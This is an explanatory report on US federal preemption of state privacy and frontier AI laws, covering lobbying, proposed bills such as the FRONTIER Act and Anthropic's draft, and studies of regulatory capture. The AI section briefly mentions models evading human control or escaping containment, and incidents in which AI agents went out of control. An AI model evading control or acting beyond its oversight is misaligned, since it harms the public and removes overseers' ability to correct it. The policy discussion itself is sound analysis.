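In April 2026 John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act after 15 months of work by a Republican group, according to Legis1. The bill is close to what the Business Roundtable requested in 2019. It would override the states' broad privacy laws. *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the bill gives people no right to sue. Regulators would have to give a company at least 45 days to fix a violation before acting, according to the law firm Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill SECURE Data Act*.

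The bill's supporters now cite the state laws as proof that it would work. PYMNTS, relaying a Politico report, described the draft as closely modeled on Kentucky's statute. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that the president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the House at a June hearing that "the model is proven." StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026) reported that members divided along party lines. Democrats want a federal floor and a right to sue, and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill "protects corporations and their bottom line" (Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*).

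Kerry (2026) judged in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy* that the bill had deepened the divide between the parties and made agreement harder. The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). It will lapse in January, when Democrats take over the House.

### California's law and Virginia's

California's voters strengthened their state's privacy law in 2020. Virginia passed the second broad state law in 2021, and most later states copied it or a slightly stricter version from Connecticut.

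| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Selling ordinary personal data | Legal until the person opts out | Legal until the person opts out |
| Browser setting that opts out of every site at once | Companies must honor it | Companies may ignore it |
| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | Legal until the person limits its use | Requires consent first |
| How much data a company may collect | What it needs for purposes customers would expect or have agreed to | What it needs for any purpose it discloses |
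| Enforcement | Attorney general and a separate privacy agency | Attorney general |
| Chance to fix a violation and avoid a penalty | Regulators decide | Guaranteed, within 30 days |
| Highest fine per violation | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Right to sue | Only for data breaches | None |

Virginia is stricter than California on sensitive data because companies there need consent before using it, while California lets consumers opt out. The maximum fines are the same in both states.

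The browser setting matters because it spares people from opting out one company at a time. If 200 companies hold someone's data and each request takes five minutes, opting out takes almost 17 hours. Few people will do that, so an opt-out right without the setting changes little about what companies do.

Limits on collection, usually called data minimization, protect customers without requiring them to do anything. Suppose a recipe app records which websites its users visit and uses that history to sell advertising. Virginia's law allows this until a user opts out, provided the app's privacy policy mentions advertising. Maryland's 2024 law allows a company to collect only what it reasonably needs for the product the customer requested. The app does not need a browsing history to provide recipes, so it could not collect one.

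### How companies shaped the state laws

The Virginia text began in Washington state, where legislators introduced a privacy bill in 2019. According to Zeng and colleagues, Microsoft's president called legislators to support it, and one of the company's policy directors marked up the final draft, crossing out sections. Microsoft's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to over $1 million in 2019. Those figures cover lobbying on every subject, so the marked-up draft is better evidence of the company's influence on the bill. The bill failed, but Virginia legislators took up a version of it two years later.

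Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* provides the strongest evidence about Virginia, because the reporters read Amazon's confidential documents. They found that Amazon wrote Virginia's privacy bill after increasing its political donations in the state tenfold over five years. Zeng and colleagues put those donations at $27,750 in 2016 and $277,500 in 2020. An Amazon lobbyist gave the text to State Senator David Marsden. At a committee hearing, Marsden introduced an expert from the Future of Privacy Forum as neutral. He mentioned that the group had some corporate funding, but not that Amazon was one of its funders and had referred him to it.

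Amazon was one of many companies that lobbied on the bill. VPAP's *HB2307*, a page from a nonprofit that tracks money in Virginia politics, lists 17 groups that chose to disclose lobbying on it, including Google, Microsoft, JP Morgan Chase and Volkswagen. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce registered as a lobbyist to support it. Consumer groups opposed the bill, and the Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021) said it gave people an "illusion of privacy." The Virginia House passed the Senate's version 89 to 9, according to Insurance Journal, and the process took about six weeks.

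Most lobbying in other states went through trade groups, above all the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In 2020, Connecticut's Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, proposed a bill with a right to sue. It failed, as did a revised version in 2021. The sponsor of the law that passed in 2022 acknowledged that its final wording was a compromise reached in talks with the coalition's lobbyist. In Utah, another coalition lobbyist appeared before a legislative committee as counsel on the state's privacy bill and said he hoped other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt it.

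Lobbyists also adjusted their advice to each state's politics. According to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, one lobbyist told Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, that companies would find Connecticut's law too hard to follow. After hearing the same lobbyist testify in Maryland that the industry would be happy with Connecticut's law, Zolnikov strengthened the Montana bill. In Kentucky, the state Senate passed Whitney Westerfield's stricter bill in 2023, but the state enacted a Virginia-style law the next year. Westerfield said that "no one could explain why" everyone had recommended Virginia's law.

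These cases are much more direct evidence of industry drafting and editing laws than the lobbying reports in Macedoni and Weinberger's research. They do not show that legislators would have chosen California's rules without the lobbying. Part-time legislatures often borrow bills from other states, and Virginia's was popular with both parties. Critics chose most of the cases, so the cases probably overstate how often lobbyists succeeded.

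### Grading the laws

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 19 broad state privacy laws passed by the end of 2024 on a 100-point scale. Nine laws received an F, and none received an A.

| Grade | States and scores |
|---|---|
| B | California 69, Maryland 52 |
| C | Colorado 42, New Jersey 36, Minnesota 34, Oregon 31, Delaware 30 |
| D | Connecticut 22, New Hampshire 22, Montana 20 |
| F | Rhode Island 18, Texas 15, Kentucky 14, Nebraska 14, Indiana 11, Virginia 11, Tennessee 6, Utah 6, Iowa 4 |

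The scorecard, which reflects the two groups' priorities, gives 22 points to government enforcement and the power to write rules, 14 to a right to sue, and 14 to limits on collecting data. The rights to see, correct and delete one's data are worth only 6 points altogether, so Virginia could give its residents all of those rights and still fail. The grades also don't account for how well a state enforces its law, although the two groups consider funding for enforcement vital. They measure how far each statute falls short of an ideal one, not how much it improved on having no statute.

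Johnson, who favors preemption, reached nearly opposite conclusions about what a good law contains. Johnson would leave out the right to sue, the browser setting and data minimization, and would guarantee companies a chance to fix violations. Such a law would be weaker on minimization than Virginia's. Of the 21 states Johnson compared, only Utah has no explicit minimization requirement.

Johnson argues mainly that private lawsuits are often meritless and make companies reluctant to offer new products. Supporters of private lawsuits point to Illinois, where people can sue under a 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans. One lawsuit there led the facial recognition company Clearview AI to agree to stop selling its face database to private companies. Both effects are plausible, and limiting the right to sue to serious violations could make companies less reluctant to offer new products.

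### Whether a weak law was better than none

Defenders of the Virginia model can fairly reply that it gave people new rights. Before 2021, Virginians could not make most companies reveal or delete their personal data. Each of these statutes, including Iowa's, is stronger than earlier law.

Critics compare the state laws shaped by industry with the stricter bills that legislators had proposed, which might never have passed. Vermont's legislature held out for a stricter law and in 2024 passed a bill with tight limits on data collection, a ban on selling sensitive data and a limited right to sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. The governor vetoed it, and the state Senate fell a few votes short of an override. In June 2026 the governor signed a law that takes effect in 2028. It has no right to sue and closely follows Connecticut's,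 as business groups had urged, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026). Vermonters therefore lost about two years by holding out and gained little. Even so, EPIC and Consumer Reports had asked legislators to vote against the 2026 bill, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

Maryland also took several years to pass a law, but its law is one of the strictest in the country. Its sponsor, Sara Love, said the heavy lobbying had made legislators more determined. Maine's strict bill narrowly failed in 2024, and the state still has no broad law. In Connecticut, Consumer Reports backed the 2022 law only to prevent a weaker one.

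The Virginia-style laws may also have made stricter laws harder to pass, even in states that never adopted the Virginia model, because lobbyists could tell each new state that departing from its neighbors would hurt business.

### Similar laws without preemption

Vermont was the 23rd state to enact a broad privacy law, according to LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. The laws are much more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. Of the 21 that Johnson compared, 19 define personal data in essentially the same words, and 17 limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary." Twenty of them give individuals no right to sue. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove 2026), a law professor's guide, also finds "more commonalities than divergences."

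Because states copied one another's privacy laws, companies got a good deal of uniformity without Congress. This weakens the argument that only federal preemption can produce uniformity, and it is another reason to doubt ITIF's trillion-dollar estimate of what differing state laws would cost.

States that copied a law can still change it later, and several have. Five states that once guaranteed companies a chance to fix violations now let regulators decide whether to offer one. Connecticut, whose law lobbyists had recommended to other states, adopted Maryland's stricter limit on data collection in 2026. In September, despite opposition from the advertising industry, Delaware banned the sale of sensitive data unless it is "strictly necessary" for something the customer requested (MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026)). By contrast, Alabama and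 Oklahoma passed new laws in 2026 that guarantee companies a chance to fix violations.

Massachusetts could go further than any of them. Its House voted 146 to 0 in June for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and let individuals sue in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The state Senate had passed a different version in 2025, but the chambers had not agreed on a final text by the November elections, when the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Voters rejected Big Tech's agenda. MA lawmakers should too* urged them to finish.

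Federal privacy bills became weaker as more states regulated, whereas Vogel's account predicts that companies will accept stricter federal rules in that situation. Five states had broad privacy laws when the House committee approved the strict 2022 bill, and about 20 had them when Republicans introduced the much weaker one in 2026. Part of the reason is that Democrats controlled the House in 2022 and Republicans did in 2026. But most of the new state laws also required little more of companies that already complied with Virginia's, so those companies had little reason to accept stricter federal rules. The SECURE Data Act would replace such laws with similar rules. It would change the most in states such as Maryland and Connecticut, where companies would no longer have to follow the stricter limits.

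## Frontier AI: what developers asked for and what has been proposed

AI developers have been asking Congress for federal rules since 2023, when no state had a law on frontier models. The large technology companies kept asking for roughly the same privacy bill, but AI developers disagree with one another about AI rules, and OpenAI has asked for nearly opposite things in different years.

### What each company asked for

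In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a license from a developer that broke its safety standards. OpenAI wrote that month that the rules should exempt less capable models. No state then had a law on frontier models for federal rules to preempt.

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a different bargain to the White House, in which developers would volunteer their models for testing by the Commerce Department and the government would shield them from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI argued that hundreds of state bills would slow American companies down, to China's benefit. Two months later a senator asked Altman about requiring government approval before a model's release, and Altman said that would be "disastrous." A license for the most capable models would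 have worked much like that approval. OpenAI probably had more to fear from the states by then, and the new administration was unlikely to agree to a licensing agency.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been the steadiest supporter of transparency laws. In August 2024 it told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits of an amended safety bill, SB 1047, probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a moratorium on state AI laws and for a federal transparency standard. In September 2025 the company endorsed California's SB 53, a narrower bill that became law. Anthropic said that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure, a version of the argument that rivals need a common minimum.

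In March 2025, Google asked the White House for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws, especially on frontier models. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft urged senators to pass a moratorium on state AI laws that year, according to the Financial Times. In public, the companies mostly let trade associations such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce speak for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Meta called SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a positive step after Governor Newsom signed it.

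CCIA, the trade group that estimated the savings from preemption at $600 billion, also opposes individual state bills. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. Lamont signed the bill.

The companies and their executives also fund political committees on opposing sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants one national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates it considers friendly to AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave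 $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

### From a moratorium to a bill with duties

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models and systems, and replaced those laws with almost nothing. Its supporters cut the term from ten years to five and exempted some laws, as long as they did not place a "disproportionate burden" on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this condition left many children's safety laws exposed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Senate then removed the whole provision.

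On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot preempt a state statute by itself. The task force has to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there was very little federal AI law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the White House's framework.

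In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its audits and fines for the largest developers and its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The federal duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, opposed passing the draft as written but would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

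Obernolte had supported the moratorium a year earlier, so his position had changed considerably. This looks like the bargain in Vogel's account, because California and New York had enacted frontier AI laws by then and Illinois legislators had just passed one. But members of Congress made the offer, while the firms in Vogel's cases had sought a federal law themselves. Concern about AI was also rising for reasons unrelated to preemption.

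The draft would have barred state laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models but allowed laws on how people use them. That line is hard to draw, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which instead names three subjects that states may not regulate. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, backed the bill after this change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Four other members, two from each party, joined Obernolte and Trahan, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

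Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The duties in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in ways that are not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Developers are grouped into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

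| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor yearly, register with the Commerce Department, report on risks from internal use |
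| Very large | Over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending in three years | Retain a licensed assessor continuously |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor's pay must not depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The licensed assessor has the harder job of deciding whether the precautions are good enough. A company could pass the audit by following a lax framework and then fail the assessment.

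A model passes the assessment if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, although few people would accept a 1% chance of a disaster that large. The assessment also doesn't account for who gets the benefits and who suffers the damage.

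Assessors must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to their recommendations, and the assessor has another seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Assessors can lose their license if models they verified prove inadequately protected, unless they had already warned about the problem. But people could sue them over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

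### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings. Both orders would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained mainly on its outputs.

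The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the developer asked on the tenth day and the department took the full 30 days to decide, the order would expire on the 45th day without a judge examining the evidence. A developer earning $20 million a day from the model could lose $900 million in that time. Letting the government act quickly creates this risk, and a developer could reasonably want judges involved earlier.

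The section would benefit developers in return, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official tried another route. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Trump administration already expects developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, and that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A statute would replace some of this pressure with deadlines, written reasons and court review.

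### The state laws it would have displaced

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

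| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, plus continuous assessment of the very largest |
| Ownership filings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
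| Government can suspend a model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1m per violation | $3m for a repeat violation | $3m for a repeat violation | $1m per violation per day, or $10m for defying an emergency order |

The July bill is at least as strict as every state law in most rows of this table. It is also stricter than the June draft, which had California's 15-day deadline and did not require ownership filings. If a developer failed to publish its framework for 30 days, California could treat that as one violation and fine it $1 million, while the July bill would allow up to $30 million. This comparison is uncertain because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws do not clearly limit what a company can owe for several violations on the same day.

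The main exception is whistleblowing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving employees no way to report violations. The bill would probably have left California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections in place, though, because its preemption clause covers reports by a developer and does not mention reports by employees.

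Even without federal preemption, SB 53 also allows a federal rule to stand in for a state one. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule as compliance with the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom for a broader version, in which the state would treat developers as complying with its requirements if they worked with federal testers or followed the European Union's code of practice.

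### How the July preemption clause worked

The July bill's ban on state rules about transparency, audits and incident reporting covered only "new substantive obligations." The text left unclear whether "new" included SB 53, which was already in force when Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the bill. Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a court might have read it differently.

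The clause would also have protected companies that the bill did not regulate, because the federal duties applied only above the computing threshold, while the clause covered anyone who built an AI model. If better methods had let a company train a dangerous model with half that much computing, it would have had no duties under the bill, and states could not have required it to report incidents or hire an auditor. The Commerce official in charge could have raised the thresholds but not lowered them.

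The bill would have preempted state laws at once, but if it had become law on January 1, 2027, developers would have had until January 1, 2028, to publish a framework that met federal requirements. Continuous assessments would have started later still, a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first assessor able to do them. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They’re Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

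### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It is the most specific request a frontier developer is known to have made, because it shows the wording the company wanted. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would assess developers, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Suppose delaying a release costs a developer $200 million, and a thorough evaluation has a 30% chance of causing a delay while a cursory one has a 2% chance. Choosing the cursory evaluator would cut the developer's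 expected cost of delay from $60 million to $4 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the cursory evaluator would risk losing its license.

The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A dangerous model might stay in use during the case, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a model could stay off the market for six weeks on weak evidence.

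Anthropic's draft would preempt the same three state laws and also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim thought its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research were good and improved on the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company promised to revise it.

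### The floor version and its rivals

The July bill would have ended Illinois's audits. The revised outline, which Trahan published on November 19, 2026, sets only minimum standards, so Illinois could keep its audits if they protected the public better than the federal ones. It is still unclear how to compare a state law with the federal one, because the state law might be stricter on audits and looser on deadlines. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

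On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

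A fuller draft existed by early December, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills now before Congress. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, a power that might let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

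Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. That is close to what Altman asked for in 2023 and rejected in 2025. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws.

### Whether safety talk serves the largest developers

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm that helps fund Leading the Future, applied Yandle's theory to AI in a June 2023 essay. In it, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and freely available models. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

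The charge that AI developers seek regulation to keep out competitors fits the 2023 licensing proposal best. The cost of a license is mostly fixed, and a new company cannot sell a covered model until it has one. OpenAI wanted to exempt less capable models, which would have spared most startups but not a newcomer trying to compete at the frontier.

It fits the FRONTIER Act much less well, because the heaviest duties fall on the companies that Andreessen and Sacks suspect. If continuous assessment cost $30 million a year, a developer that spent $10 billion over three years would pay $90 million for it, or 0.9% of its spending. A startup would pay nothing, so the rule would slightly help smaller competitors. A large developer might still gain if the assessments reassured its customers, but an honest company that wanted to be checked might gain in the same way.

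Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has observed that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against their competitors, which is a reason not to treat every request for regulation as an attempt to crush rivals. The AI industry offers partial exceptions. Besides the licensing proposal, OpenAI urged the United States and its closest partners in March 2025 to ban some Chinese AI models, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong competitor. OpenAI cited security risks, which may well have been its real reason, but a ban would also have removed rivals.

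### Whether preemption is a way to avoid rules

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Haworth argued that the draft would give OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic lighter oversight than state laws do. The moratorium is good evidence for this view, because its supporters offered almost nothing in exchange for overriding the states.

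The July bill is harder to describe as an escape from state law, since it would have added duties that California and New York do not impose. The state laws are also modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state bills matching what developers already did became law, while stricter ones failed. A developer that already publishes a safety framework and tests its models gains little by escaping a law that requires both.

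A ceiling would be more useful to developers because it would also limit future state laws. Hashim expected stronger state laws soon, after several incidents that summer in which AI agents went out of control. States also tighten laws they first copied from industry-friendly ones, as Connecticut and Delaware did with privacy. The July preemption had no end date, so it would have blocked such changes on its three subjects until Congress acted again. Anthropic's draft would have been even more rigid, because the Commerce Department could not have updated the standards either. Nat Purser of AVERI objected that a bill preempting state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

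### The firms' own reasons

Developers say federal rules would lower compliance costs and set a common minimum that rivals cannot undercut, and that national security questions belong with the federal government. The last point is fair, since states have no intelligence agencies and cannot easily test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. But accepting it does not rule out letting states ask for more disclosure.

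Anthropic may have had another reason. Hashim thinks it wrote its draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. If so, Anthropic wanted a statute partly for the same reason crypto firms did, to limit what a hostile administration could do. That would explain why it wanted judges to decide whether to block a model, but not why it wanted to stop the states from suspending one.

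### Who backs the floor version

The floor version should appeal to some developers. A developer worried about careless rivals would get a federal minimum that binds all of them. A developer worried about the executive branch would also benefit if the revised bill kept the limits on other federal shutdowns. Developers that mainly want uniform rules would gain much less, because they would have to meet the federal requirements and any stricter state ones.

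No frontier AI developer appears to have publicly endorsed the floor version. Even the July bill, which included a ceiling, had little visible support from the companies. Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations that month, all of them policy or advocacy groups, and CCIA was not among them. The companies' silence since November is weak evidence of how they view the floor version, because companies seldom endorse an outline before they have seen the text. Anthropic seems the most likely to endorse it first, since it endorsed SB 53 and has already agreed to rewrite its own preemption clause.

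## What studies of regulatory capture have measured

Hashim and Mowshowitz are making informed guesses about Anthropic's motives, and most accusations of regulatory capture depend on similar guesses. For about three decades, researchers have tried to find stronger evidence by collecting large numbers of rules, bills and lobbying records and checking who got what they wanted.

### What would count as proof

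Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore be able to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is in the case at hand, precisely enough that a critic could show the claim to be wrong.
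2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first step, defining the public interest, is often the hardest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could use the statutes Congress has passed to measure it. That works for agency rules, because a critic can compare the EPA's solvent rules with the 2016 chemicals law. It helps much less in judging the statutes themselves, and each of the five industries asked Congress for a statute.

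The third step rules out the common shortcut of inferring capture from firms' gains. The economist Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could also have lasted because of inertia, public support, or the Senate filibuster and other obstacles to changing any law. The same doubt applies to the appliance makers who defended efficiency standards they had already met.

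In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president in a letter not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come round to the "business and railroad view of things." The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out for decades, comes closest to meeting their standard, but they say it is still hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy.

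Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government repealed the rule or started again. Suppose a safety rule would have a net public benefit of $100 million a year. If lobbying removes some requirements and cuts the net benefit to $60 million, the capture is weak. If lobbying turns the rule into a barrier that raises prices and leaves the public with a net loss of $20 million a year, the capture is strong.

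The calculation changes when a federal rule preempts state laws. If the rule worth $60 million displaces state laws that were worth $80 million, the public is $20 million a year worse off than it would have been without the rule. A federal law can therefore look more captured when compared with the state laws it replaced than when compared with no law at all.

Carpenter and Moss count some preemption as a form of what they call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed instead of acquiring new ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss say that most of the recent alarm about capture concerns this kind, whereas Stigler worried about barriers to entry. In their closing chapter, they write that most, and perhaps all, regulatory systems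 are weakly captured. They suspect that strong capture is far less common, but nobody has counted.

### Comments on proposed rules

Influence through public comments is the easiest kind to study because agencies publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule. A researcher can see what each group asked for and whether the text changed.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters, but not other commenters, influenced the content of final rules. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), some earlier studies had found little sign of disproportionate business influence.

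Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) studied forty rules and 1,444 comments and found that congressional attention constrained the influence of interest groups. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, however, found that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they mobilize more legislators, and that legislators disproportionately support coalitions led by private interests such as business.

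None of this shows that the influence did harm. Suppose an agency proposes that glue makers test every batch for solvent, at a cost of $10 million a year. A manufacturer shows that testing one batch in twenty would catch nearly every violation for $500,000, and the agency agrees. A study of comments would record a win for business, though the public would have gained too. Fan and Yao (2026) report in *Who Gets Heeded?* that most of the comments Libgober and Rashin read on high-stakes financial rules simply supplied information, and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. But the information may be one-sided. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that opponents of tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest.

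Fan and Yao tried to measure influence more finely by splitting each rule into its separate obligations, such as a deadline, an exposure limit or a reporting duty. They took 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022 and used a language model to match the comments to the obligations they discussed. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that drew five or more comments, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

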